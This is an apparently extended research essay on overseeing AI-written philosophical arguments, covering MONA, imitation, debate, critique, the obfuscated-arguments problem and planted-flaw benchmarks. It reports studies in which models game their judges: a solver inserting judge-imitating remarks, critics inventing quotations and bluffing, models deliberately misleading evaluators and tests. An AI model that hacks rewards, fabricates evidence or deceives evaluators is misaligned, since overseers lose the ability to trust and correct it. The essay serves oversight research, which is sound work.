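The method helps more when a model works in stages. Suppose it first proposes a definition of "better for" and later builds an argument on it. Ordinary training rewards a definition vague enough to get the later argument approved. MONA rewards the definition only for what the evaluator thinks of it at the time, so the model has no incentive to make it vague for the sake of the later argument. The evaluator may still approve a vague definition by mistake. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger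 than evaluators can judge accurately, and in philosophy such steps may be very small.

The method can discourage good work that looks bad at first. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that puzzled experts until after the game, and that MONA would probably never have taught. An original philosophical argument may likewise start from a premise that seems pointless until the reader reaches the conclusion. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the models of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought people could still detect and correct.

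### Imitating good human reasoning

With imitation, developers train the model to make human examples more probable, and no evaluator scores what the model writes, so imitation selects much less for approval. If 5% of human drafts contain an equivocation that readers love, a perfect imitator equivocates in 5% of its drafts. Keeping only the readers' favourite of 16 drafts would raise that to as much as 56%. The results in school mathematics are consistent with this, since faulty steps led to a smaller share of the right answers in the imitator than in the model rewarded for answers.

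Some selection remains, because somebody chose the examples, and referees and readers approved most published philosophy before it could enter a training set. But human authors wrote a limited number of drafts, and no training process had adjusted those authors to exploit their referees. Uesato and colleagues point out that the distinction breaks down if developers train a model to imitate examples that users rated highly, because this training starts to resemble reinforcement learning on the ratings.

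Imitation may also cap quality at the human level. Training rewards the model for matching its examples, so an argument better than any of them gets no extra reward. The cap could be well below the level of the best philosophers if the examples include average work. An imitator will copy mistakes that human authors share, including any habitual shift in the meaning of "better for". It could still be useful by producing more good arguments than people can, and producing them faster.

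Carlsmith considers training a model on the work of one excellent researcher, whom he calls Bob. If the model reliably matched the quality of Bob's work, people could trust it on questions where they can't check the answers. He leaves open whether this is possible, particularly with limited writing from Bob and no access to his thoughts. A published argument rarely records the ideas its author tried and dropped, so a model may learn what finished philosophy looks like without learning how to tell a good idea from a bad one. In his essay on human-like philosophy, Carlsmith suggests collecting examples of people extending concepts to new cases that arise in practice, which he values more than the broad theoretical arguments in most academic papers.

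Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can do better than imitation. If the approval for an action equals the reward an expert could expect to earn after it, a model trained perfectly with MONA earns at least as much reward as the expert, while a perfect imitator earns only the same amount. The theorem covers only the reward that developers measure, so if that reward is an evaluator's approval, the model is guaranteed to get at least as much approval as the expert, but its work may be less sound.

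### Judging how a model reasons

Process-focused evaluation doesn't require changing training. Carlsmith gives the example of a textbook on string theory. Output-focused evaluation means checking the book's claims, while process-focused evaluation means looking into its authors' reputations and the peer review it went through. Process-focused evaluation is more useful to a reader who can't follow the physics. For AI systems, Carlsmith recommends behavioural tests and transparency tools.

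Evaluators can use behavioural tests to estimate how a model generalizes from its training to cases that people can't check. If they can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success on level 2 is some evidence about level 3. In philosophy, level 1 might be arguments with plain logical errors, level 2 arguments with subtle but undisputed equivocations, and level 3 disputes about creating happy people. The inference is weaker than in physics because philosophers may disagree about the disputed cases for reasons that never arise in the easier ones.

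Carlsmith also proposes that researchers let models reflect on their own ethical views, and perhaps modify themselves, in a safely contained setting, and watch what they do. Researchers could see whether a model gives up a principle after a good counterexample or keeps adding exceptions. But a model that has learned what evaluators admire could appear open-minded in such a test without reasoning any better.

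Transparency tools look for evidence inside the model. With the strongest tools, people could tell that a model was trying its hardest to find the truth, which would count in favour of an argument they couldn't assess themselves. Weaker tools might only rule out certain kinds of deception. Even that can be difficult, and the probe that Wen and colleagues tried largely failed at it. A sincere model may also make unsound arguments, for example by using "better for" in two senses without noticing, as people do.

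A model that deliberately misleads its evaluators can spoil the evidence from both behavioural tests and transparency tools, which is why Carlsmith gives priority to detecting such models. Training can also spoil this evidence without deliberate deception. If developers reward a model for passing the tests, its results are weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Developers who want to keep relying on these tests and tools should not use the results to reward the model or to choose which version to release.

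## Asking for the strongest opposing case

A reader who approves the smooth draft about happy people may never have seen the case against it. A project can require every argument to come with the strongest objections to it, so that evaluators can test the argument against them. The quality of those objections depends on who writes them and what the writer is rewarded for.

### Who writes the objections

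In *self-critique*, the model that wrote the argument adds objections to it and answers them. In *external critique*, a separate model looks for flaws in the draft. In *debate*, two models defend opposite sides before a judge, and each earns its reward by winning. If r is the share of approval that the argument gets, from 0 to 1, the rewards are:

| Practice | Author's reward | Objector's reward |
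|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | r | r, since author and objector are the same model |
| External critique | r | whatever the developers choose, such as a payment for each flaw that reviewers confirm |
| Debate | r | 1 − r |

A model that criticises itself gains approval by raising objections it can easily answer. Suppose the smooth draft scores 80. Adding the objection that more people would crowd the planet, and replying that the user had set aside effects on others, raises the score to 84. Admitting that the draft may use "better for" in two senses lowers it to 62. Training on approval then teaches the model to discuss crowding and leave out the equivocation. These numbers are invented, but the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe pooled experiments on persuasive messages in 1999 and found a similar pattern. One-sided messages persuaded people less than messages that raised and refuted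 opposing points, but more than messages that raised them without refuting them.

Telling the model to give the strongest objection doesn't change its incentive to give a weak one. Even a model that sincerely looks for the best objection may miss it, because whatever led it to equivocate can also stop it from noticing the equivocation.

A separate critic has no stake in the draft. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also reported flaws that didn't exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

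Elasky and colleagues then tested when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. A proposer solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. Critics never had to attack an answer they judged correct. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the discussion. For comparison, other judges saw the proposer defend its solution with no critic involved.

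In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale. The improvement came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, and they rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked much less for itself once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge. Further rounds of reply and counter-reply after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

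A philosophy project could easily copy this design, but it would have trouble finding out whether its critic is better than its judge, because it would lack the tests that programmers have.

### Why debate might favour the truth

If developers rewarded a critic for objections that the evaluator accepts, the critic would learn to write persuasive objections, whether or not they were sound. In a debate, both sides will also try to persuade, but the method relies on each to expose the flaws in the other's arguments.

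Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI models in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two copies of a model take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If so, a model that expects a capable opponent does best by telling the truth, and training both sides to win produces honest answers.

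The premise is plausible when a claim rests on many smaller ones. Suppose an argument has ten parts, each part has ten supporting claims, and each of those has ten more. A judge would have to check 1,000 claims to verify the whole argument. A liar would have to make all 1,000 withstand attack, because an opponent who knows which claim is false can lead the judge to it in three moves, and the judge then has to check only that claim.

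Irving, Christiano and Amodei also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters defending different digits chose them. The debaters could not misreport a pixel, but nothing comparable stops a debater in philosophy from misdescribing an argument.

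### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Most early experiments with text gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about short stories before judges who had not read the stories. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one advocate defends an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors in consultancy came from advocates who obscured the relevant evidence.

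In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human advocates with language models. The questions came from the hardest part of QuALITY, the set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues also used. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one, over three rounds with strict word limits. Both could quote the story, and a program showed the judge which quotations matched the text exactly.

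| What the judge had | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also sampled many versions of each advocate's argument, 16 in the main experiments, and had a model that had not seen the story pick the one most likely to persuade the judge. This is best-of-n selection for approval. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

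In consultancy, selection helped advocates of wrong answers more than advocates of right ones. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and selection raises these rates to 90% and 75%. If half the answers are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 65% to 57.5%, even though the judge accepts more of the right answers.

In debate, both advocates become more persuasive, and what matters is the difference between them. Khan and colleagues measured it with Elo ratings, which chess players use. If the advocate of the right answer is rated Δ points above the other, its chance of winning is

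1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

A rating lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. Among the debaters tested, the more persuasive ones had a larger lead when defending the right answer, so selecting for approval on both sides made the right answer more likely to win.

Part of that lead came from the quotations. Judges became less accurate when debaters could give arguments but no quotations, and they did better with quotations alone than with both. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, an advocate of a wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right. The models' training in honesty may have helped too, since they often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, despite prompts designed to discourage it. A model without that training might defend falsehoods better.

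The comparison with consultancy also overstates debate's advantage. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, treats consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, but a model trained with RLHF is not usually assigned a wrong answer half the time. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues let the proposer defend its own answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also uses consultants who choose their own side.

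Debate appears to help less when the judge can see everything the debaters see. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested it on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weak models judging stronger ones. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but not reliably more accurate than when they answered alone. Stronger debaters improved accuracy by less than in the story experiments. Philosophy resembles these tasks more than the stories, because a reader of the happy-people argument already has every premise in front of her.

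### Debates about claims that people already have views on

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people who already had opinions about the subject, as few do about an unfamiliar science-fiction story. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o played the advocates and could cite sources.

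Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views and judges without them both gained about 7 points from debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was large only for the mainstream judges, because consultants often talked them out of correct answers. Judges who began with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

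Debate also improved calibration. The Brier loss of the judges' confidence was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed the debaters' special access to evidence. They wrote pairs of true and false claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in turns of at most 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

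Human judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while those in consultancies fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain is encouraging, but the debate group began ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Based on the percentages, that group had 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing.

Model judges did less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of model judges discuss a debate after reading it. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

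### Training models to win

Researchers made all these debaters by prompting existing models or selecting their best arguments. Training is a harder test, because it lets debaters learn a judge's weaknesses. Earlier attempts to train debaters had not made judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the first attempt that did. In it, a model practised debating against copies of itself on the same kind of story questions.

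*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate protects the judge during long training. One Gemini model learned to solve hard mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker Gemini model judged whether each answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of eight judgements in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. In the comparison runs, the judge saw the solution without a critique. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, never in training.

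Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting remarks that imitated it. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain because researchers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

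The critics did not become honest, however. Kenton and colleagues told some of them to confirm correct solutions and point out only real flaws, but training overrode this instruction because critics lost reward when they agreed with the solver. These critics ended up quibbling over the wording of problems, just like critics told to attack. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply in a further round improved the judge's verdicts, although both sides had learned to bluff and to write in capitals for emphasis.

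The researchers also set limits of 50 to 150 words on critiques. In early runs without a limit, critics wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because length impressed the judge. The researchers think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless someone restrains them. They report that Wells and colleagues, in concurrent work, found critics winning with spurious objections even as solvers became more accurate.

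A limit of 150 words may be enough to report an arithmetic mistake, but an objection to the happy-people argument has to separate two senses of "better for", show which premise fails in each, and anticipate the agony case. A judge could easily prefer a short slogan about people who don't exist. Kenton and colleagues also caution that when nothing can settle who is right, judges may find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones.

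### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even an honest and skilful debater can lose to a false argument if she knows it is false but can't identify the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after trying out debates between people.

Suppose N is a 600-digit product of two secret primes. One debater claims that N is prime and divides the claim into 1,000 parts, each stating that no number in a certain range divides N. Together the ranges run up to the square root of N. A quick test shows the opponent that N is not prime, so she knows that one part is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factor. To win, she must pick the right range out of 1,000, then the right part of that range, and so on for about 100 rounds. That amounts to factoring N, which nobody can do with today's computers.

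The liar doesn't know where the flaw is either, and doesn't need to. If the judge can't follow the quick test, the opponent can only insist there is a mistake somewhere. The judge can't accept that as a winning reply, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about any long, correct argument.

People can know that a conclusion is false long before they can explain what is wrong with the argument for it. Almost everyone who heard Zeno's argument that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise knew that he could, but finding the error in the argument took more than two thousand years, and some philosophers still dispute the explanation.

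In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* to deal with the problem. A prover model defends a claim, and an estimator model assigns probabilities.

1. The prover divides the claim into smaller claims that together support it.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability.
3. The prover says that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim.
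4. They repeat this until they reach something the judge can check.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In the example, she can give each of the 1,000 parts a probability of 99.9%. If the judge treats the parts as independent, the probability of the whole claim is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which is too low to accept. To raise it, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, and he knows no more than she does about where the factor lies.

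Some correct arguments fail too. If N were prime, an honest prover using the same 1,000 parts would face the same estimates, and he could hardly show that 99.9% should have been 100%. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore assume *stability*, which means roughly that small errors in the probabilities of the parts make little difference to the whole. Under that assumption, they prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent uses.

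A long chain of philosophical steps is unstable in this sense. An argument that gives several independent reasons, any one of which would be enough, can be much more stable. If there are five such reasons and each holds with probability 60%, the probability that at least one holds is 99%. Lowering each to 55% only reduces that probability to 98%.

Reasons in philosophy are seldom independent, though. Five arguments for creating happy people may all assume that existence can be better for someone, and if that assumption is false, all five fail. Bowkis and colleagues think that debate and similar methods still lack a good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated. The method has also had other difficulties in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models in the two roles, on long texts with checkable answers. Although they carefully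 matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, they describe the outcome as a study of misaligned incentives.

### When a debate ends in clashing intuitions

Quoting the text can settle a debate about a story, but a debate about whether to create happy people usually ends with a case that the two sides see differently, such as that of a child who would live in agony. Both debaters may have described the case fairly and reasoned without mistakes. The judge then has to decide whether it gives any support to creating a happy child, and she relies on the intuitions she had before the debate.

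Those intuitions could be wrong. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning, though most people think it makes no difference. A debater defending this unintuitive answer can invite the judge to play the game a hundred times. If the correct view about creating people is also unintuitive, its defender can't offer the judge a similar test.

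Selection could then favour wrong answers. Under the Elo formula, a defender of the right answer who is 100 points behind wins 36% of debates. If both sides become more persuasive and the gap widens to 200 points, the win rate falls to 24%. Khan and colleagues found that persuasiveness widened the gap in favour of the right answer, but they could tell only because they knew the right answers. The win rates alone would look the same if the favoured answer were wrong.

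One debater may also put less effort into its case than the other. If training has inclined a model toward one view in population ethics, it may defend the opposing view weakly, much as the models in the story debates conceded when assigned wrong answers. A project can check for this by having people who hold the opposing view read the case made for it.

Some theories of argument would treat the outcome of a debate as more than evidence of soundness. In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman contrasts the rhetorical standard, on which a valid argument is one that persuades its audience, with Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's standard, on which a valid argument is one that no opponent's strategy can undermine in a structured discussion. The rhetorical standard equates soundness with approval, unless the audience is ideally rational. The second standard explains why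 debate is worth trying, but it requires an argument to survive every strategy an opponent might use, and a model that has withstood one opponent for three rounds has survived only a few. Bricman therefore suggests asking how much attack an argument can withstand within given limits of time, attempts and skill.

### Devil's advocates

Research on human judgement suggests that opposing arguments can help even when nobody picks a winner. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people with strong views on capital punishment two studies, one supporting each side. People tend to find fault with the study whose conclusion they dislike. Asking them to be fair and unbiased didn't help, but it did help to ask whether they would have judged the same methods the same way if the results had supported the other side.

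Considering reasons against one's own answer also improves calibration. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found in 1980 that people became less overconfident about general-knowledge questions after writing down reasons their chosen answer might be wrong, but not after writing down reasons in its favour.

More objections are not always better. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna and colleagues asked people to think of ways a past event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten found the task hard and came to see the actual outcome as more predictable than before, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched. A model can easily generate ten objections, which removes that difficulty, but it may pad the list with weak ones. Readers who find the first few objections weak may reasonably expect little from the rest.

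Whether the dissenter sincerely disagrees also matters. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of laboratory studies found that groups with a devil's advocate, someone assigned to criticise a plan, made better decisions than those that relied on expert advice alone. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that a person who really disagreed stimulated better thinking than any of three versions of a devil's advocate. A model assigned to a side is playing a role, and readers know it. In population ethics, a project can partly address this by building the opposing case from the work of sincere critics such as Parfit and Broome.

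### What a good objection gives the reader

A useful objection to the smooth draft can be short: the existence premise fails in the loss sense, and the nurse example doesn't support the reason premise in the preference sense.

A defender can respond with the agony case. The reader may still not know who is right, but she can now see that the nurse example supports only one reading, and that the dispute depends on whether reasons to prevent bad lives imply reasons to create good ones. She can lower her score for the draft without giving up its conclusion.

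When a judge must name a winner, her verdict leaves out most of what the exchange shows and rewards whichever side her intuitions already favoured. A project could instead ask her which step each side rejects and what each must accept as a result. It could then reward the critic when readers answer these questions more accurately with the objection than without it. The correct answers would be what the two sides themselves say they reject and accept, which they can report even though nobody knows who is right.

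Defenders of the total view can also judge whether an objection needs an answer, and defenders of person-affecting views can judge whether the reply describes their position fairly. Both judgements are still approval, but they come from readers with little wish to grant the point. Defenders of the total view would reject the crowding objection at once, because the argument it targets sets aside effects on others.

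Evaluators need to see the objection before they score the draft, and the author shouldn't be able to choose among critics. If the author can ask ten critics and publish the objection that is easiest to answer, the result has the same problem as an objection the author wrote.

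## Testing the remedies on questions with known answers

Researchers have to count how often evaluators approve bad arguments to find out whether an objection, a set of step marks or a stated probability has made them harder to mislead. Disputed philosophical questions have no agreed answers to check approvals against, but researchers can test a remedy on substitute questions whose answers they know and the evaluators don't. They then have to decide how far the results apply to disputed questions such as whether to create happy people.

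### Where the answers could come from

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes for tasks that nobody can mark reliably. One is a task that specialists find easy to judge and non-specialists find hard. Specialists supply the answers, non-specialists act as evaluators, and researchers measure how much a remedy helps the non-specialists. The other is a research problem that somebody solved after the model's training data ended. Older models are useful for this because more problems have been solved since their data ended.

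Philosophy has plenty of material for the specialist design. A Kant scholar can tell when a draft credits him with a view he rejected, and a logician can tell when it confuses "necessarily, someone wins" with "someone necessarily wins". But specialists can label only the flaws they recognise, so this design can't cover errors that the whole profession makes.

Recently solved problems are scarcer because philosophers seldom settle a question. When they do, it is often because of a theorem or counterexample that others could check quickly, so a test built from these problems would contain too many easy cases.

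Formal questions in philosophy also have answers, and *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* suggests that AI could soon be a useful assistant for writing formal philosophical proofs. John Harsanyi, for example, proved in 1955 that a form of utilitarianism follows from a few conditions on rational preference. One condition is that the preferences of the social planner, who ranks outcomes for everyone, obey the axioms of expected utility theory. A draft that derives utilitarianism from the other conditions alone is provably flawed, but many readers would miss the gap.

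Decision theory offers similar questions. In Newcomb's problem, a player may take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Philosophers disagree about what to do, but they agree that causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes and evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed one. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems among earlier work that asks models what a theory implies or which theory they favour. Questions about what a theory implies test whether evaluators can follow an argument from its premises, but not whether they can tell which premises are plausible.

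### Planting a flaw

Researchers can also damage a good argument and compare the damaged version with the original, which doesn't have to be perfect.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) created questions with known answers from proposals for machine-learning experiments. They reconstructed each proposal from a published paper, then made a second version with one methodological flaw. A typical proposal was about 1,050 words long, and a typical edit changed 2% of the text. Models had to pick the sounder proposal in each of 1,858 pairs. Each model judged every pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times, so guessing would score 25%.

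Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time in a single order but only 43% of the time in both orders. When a model was right in only one order, that was usually the order that showed the original first. In those cases the model generally identified the planted flaw in its explanation, so its correct answer was not just luck. Yet it chose the flawed proposal when the order was reversed, much as philosophers' verdicts on moral cases shifted with the order of the cases.

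Some of the models' mistakes resemble those seen with the smooth draft. In one case, a model preferred a flawed proposal because the proposal openly disclosed the information leak that spoiled the experiment. Other models favoured flawed designs for being specific or conventional. So an evaluator who learns to reward candour and detail can reward the sentence that contains the flaw.

Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs from the benchmark that a group of models had already solved in both orders, which makes the remaining set harder than a random sample. Based on human review of a sample, an estimated 86% of the pairs are valid, so a perfect judge who guessed on the other 14% would score about 90%.

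Whether model judges catch a flaw also depends on what kind it is. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, includes a test with 60 steps that have one wrong digit and 60 that have a conceptual defect, which misstates a rule, criterion or formula without changing any number. Four model judges each saw the flawed and original versions of a step separately. No judge labelled more than about a third of the conceptual defects as errors, or more than 33 of the 60 if a vaguer label also counts. A shift in the meaning of "better for" is also a conceptual defect, since every sentence can look right on its own.

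Planted errors don't always mislead models. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), models acting as court judges read material from counsel that contained a planted error, with the correct record also available. The error reached only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), though the models may have remembered the real cases. But the judges rarely pointed it out. They corrected it 9% of the time under the ordinary instructions and 25% when the instructions stated their duty to do so. A test of evaluators should therefore record whether they accept a flawed argument and, if they reject it, whether they can name the flaw.

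In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), experts in each subject also confirm that each flawed solution contains an error and what that error is. Researchers can then see whether an oversight method finds real errors or relies on shortcuts that would fail on harder problems. For instance, if every flawed argument in a test is slightly longer than its original, evaluators can do well by preferring shorter arguments.

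Even well-made planted flaws may differ from those that selection for approval produces. An editor plants flaws she can think of, while selection favors flaws that evaluators tend to miss. A remedy might therefore catch most planted flaws but few of those produced by selection.

### Rating arguments on open questions

Cooper and colleagues tried to get closer to real philosophy. They argue that an argument is easier to judge than a conclusion, especially when the argument responds to a particular text. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that an objection about infinite populations is irrelevant to someone who has limited her claim to finite ones.

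They collected 951 critiques of short texts on ethics, decision theory, AI safety, politics and other subjects, and rated each critique by hand. The ratings cover how central the attacked point is, how successfully the critique attacks it, and whether its claims are correct and clear, among other things. One of the texts claims to derive an "ought" from an "is":

- "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs.
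- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. According to another critique, the second premise is the normative one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do. The three raters gave that critique between 0.95 and 1.

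Cooper and colleagues had models rate critiques of the same text. A model's loss measured how often it put pairs of critiques in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs that the human rater thought far apart. Random ratings had an average loss of 0.173. GPT-5, the best of the models tested in 2025, had a loss of 0.080. More capable models generally did better. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference, and for Claude Sonnet 4 the loss was slightly higher with reasoning (0.112) than without (0.098).

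The dataset is useful for philosophy because it contains real philosophical disagreements, but its labels still record approval. One person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the critiques, and the ranking above measures agreement with her. The raters discussed large disagreements and kept their original scores, so the labels reflect more thought than quick verdicts would. Critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, and long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong, so a model judging them could score well by recognising from the style who wrote each one.

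Raters can disagree often even about counterexamples, which are among the easiest objections to confirm. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had two copies of a model take turns, one finding a counterexample to a definition and the other repairing the definition, for 20 concepts such as "friend" and "to lie". Five people with philosophical or linguistic training and Claude Opus 4.5 then judged 60 of the counterexamples. The people accepted 32% on average, and Claude accepted 60%. Claude accepted the counterexample in 96 of the 108 cases where it disagreed with a person.

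The human raters also disagreed with each other. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Everyone accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to "a game is an activity done for fun", but the raters split over whether a mother who says "You left the milk out again" is accusing her child of doing something wrong. Clear cases like the poker player can provide gold labels for a test, while disputed cases can provide only a majority vote.

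Over 50 rounds of repair, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but Opus 4.5's ratings of the definitions' accuracy stopped improving after two rounds. A project that lets models criticise and repair an argument over many rounds shouldn't assume that the last version is the soundest.

### An experiment

A team could combine these materials to compare the remedies. It would collect 400 claims from formal parts of philosophy, half of them true and half false. One false claim might be that the total view ranks a world of 10 billion people with a well-being of 80 each above a world of 100 billion people with a well-being of 10 each. The claim is false because the totals are 800 billion and 1,000 billion. A draft could defend it by arguing that the first world is better on the total view because people there are better off. This argument moves from an average to a total, a shift much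 like the one in "better for", but defenders of every view would agree that it is a mistake. Specialists from opposing camps would check each answer and remove any claim they disagreed about.

A model would then write up to 64 drafts defending each claim, and a reward model trained on one group's approval would pick the highest scorer. Choosing from 1, 4, 16 and 64 drafts would show how the effect changes as selection gets stronger. A different group of judges would read the winning drafts, accept or reject each one, and name any flaw they found. The main outcome is the *false acceptance* rate, the share of flawed arguments that judges accept. Any defence of a false claim is flawed, but a true claim can also get a bad argument, so specialists would have to check the winning defences of true claims.

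At 64 drafts, the team would compare five arms.

| Arm | How the argument reaches the judges |
|---|---|
| Comparison | The draft with the highest approval score, alone |
| Less selection | A random draft from the six with the highest scores |
| Calibrated probability | The highest-scoring draft, with a separate model's probability that it is sound |
| Step scores | The draft with the highest marks for its separate steps |
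| Opposing case | The highest-scoring draft, with a critic's strongest objection |

The model that gives probabilities would train on other questions with known answers. The critic would object to sound drafts as well as flawed ones, because otherwise an objection alone would reveal the answer.

Suppose judges in the comparison arm accept half of the flawed arguments, and the team wants to detect a remedy that lowers this to 40%. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, each arm needs

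n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

judgements of flawed arguments. Judges should see as many sound arguments as flawed ones, which makes 770 judgements per arm.

That figure assumes independent judgements and a single comparison. If each judge reads ten flawed arguments, and judgements by the same person are correlated at 0.05, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 560. Testing four remedies also makes a false success more likely. Dividing the 5% threshold by four corrects for this and raises the number further, to about 790. To find out whether a remedy works less well at 64 drafts than at 4, the team would need about twice as many judgements in each group as for a simple comparison, because it would be measuring a difference between two differences.

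The team also has to report how many sound arguments judges accept, because a remedy may mostly make judges stricter about all arguments. Suppose a remedy lowers acceptance of flawed arguments from 50% to 40% and of sound ones from 80% to 70%. If half of the arguments are sound, the share of accepted arguments that are sound rises only from about 62% to 64%.

Assigning the claims makes the rate of false acceptance easy to measure, but it biases the comparison against the arm with less selection. Every draft defending a false claim is flawed, so choosing a different draft can make the argument less convincing but cannot make it sound. A second run should let the model choose which answer to defend and count how many approved arguments reach the wrong answer.

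### Penalising approval for wrong answers

The same questions could be used for training. On a question with a provable answer, developers can see when evaluators have approved something false, and they can penalise the model for having convinced them. For example, a correct answer that wins approval might earn 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and a wrong answer that wins approval −c. If the model thinks its answer is right with probability p, and its way of writing wins approval with probability a whether or not the answer is right, its expected reward is

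a × (p − c(1 − p)).

A more persuasive draft earns more reward when the bracket is positive and less when it is negative, in which case the model does better by writing a draft that evaluators will reject. The sign changes at p = c/(1 + c), the same threshold as in the confidence targets of Kalai and colleagues. A model that learned this rule well would be convincing only when it had reason to be confident. An ordinary reward for correct answers doesn't have this effect, since a wrong answer earns nothing whether or not evaluators accept it.

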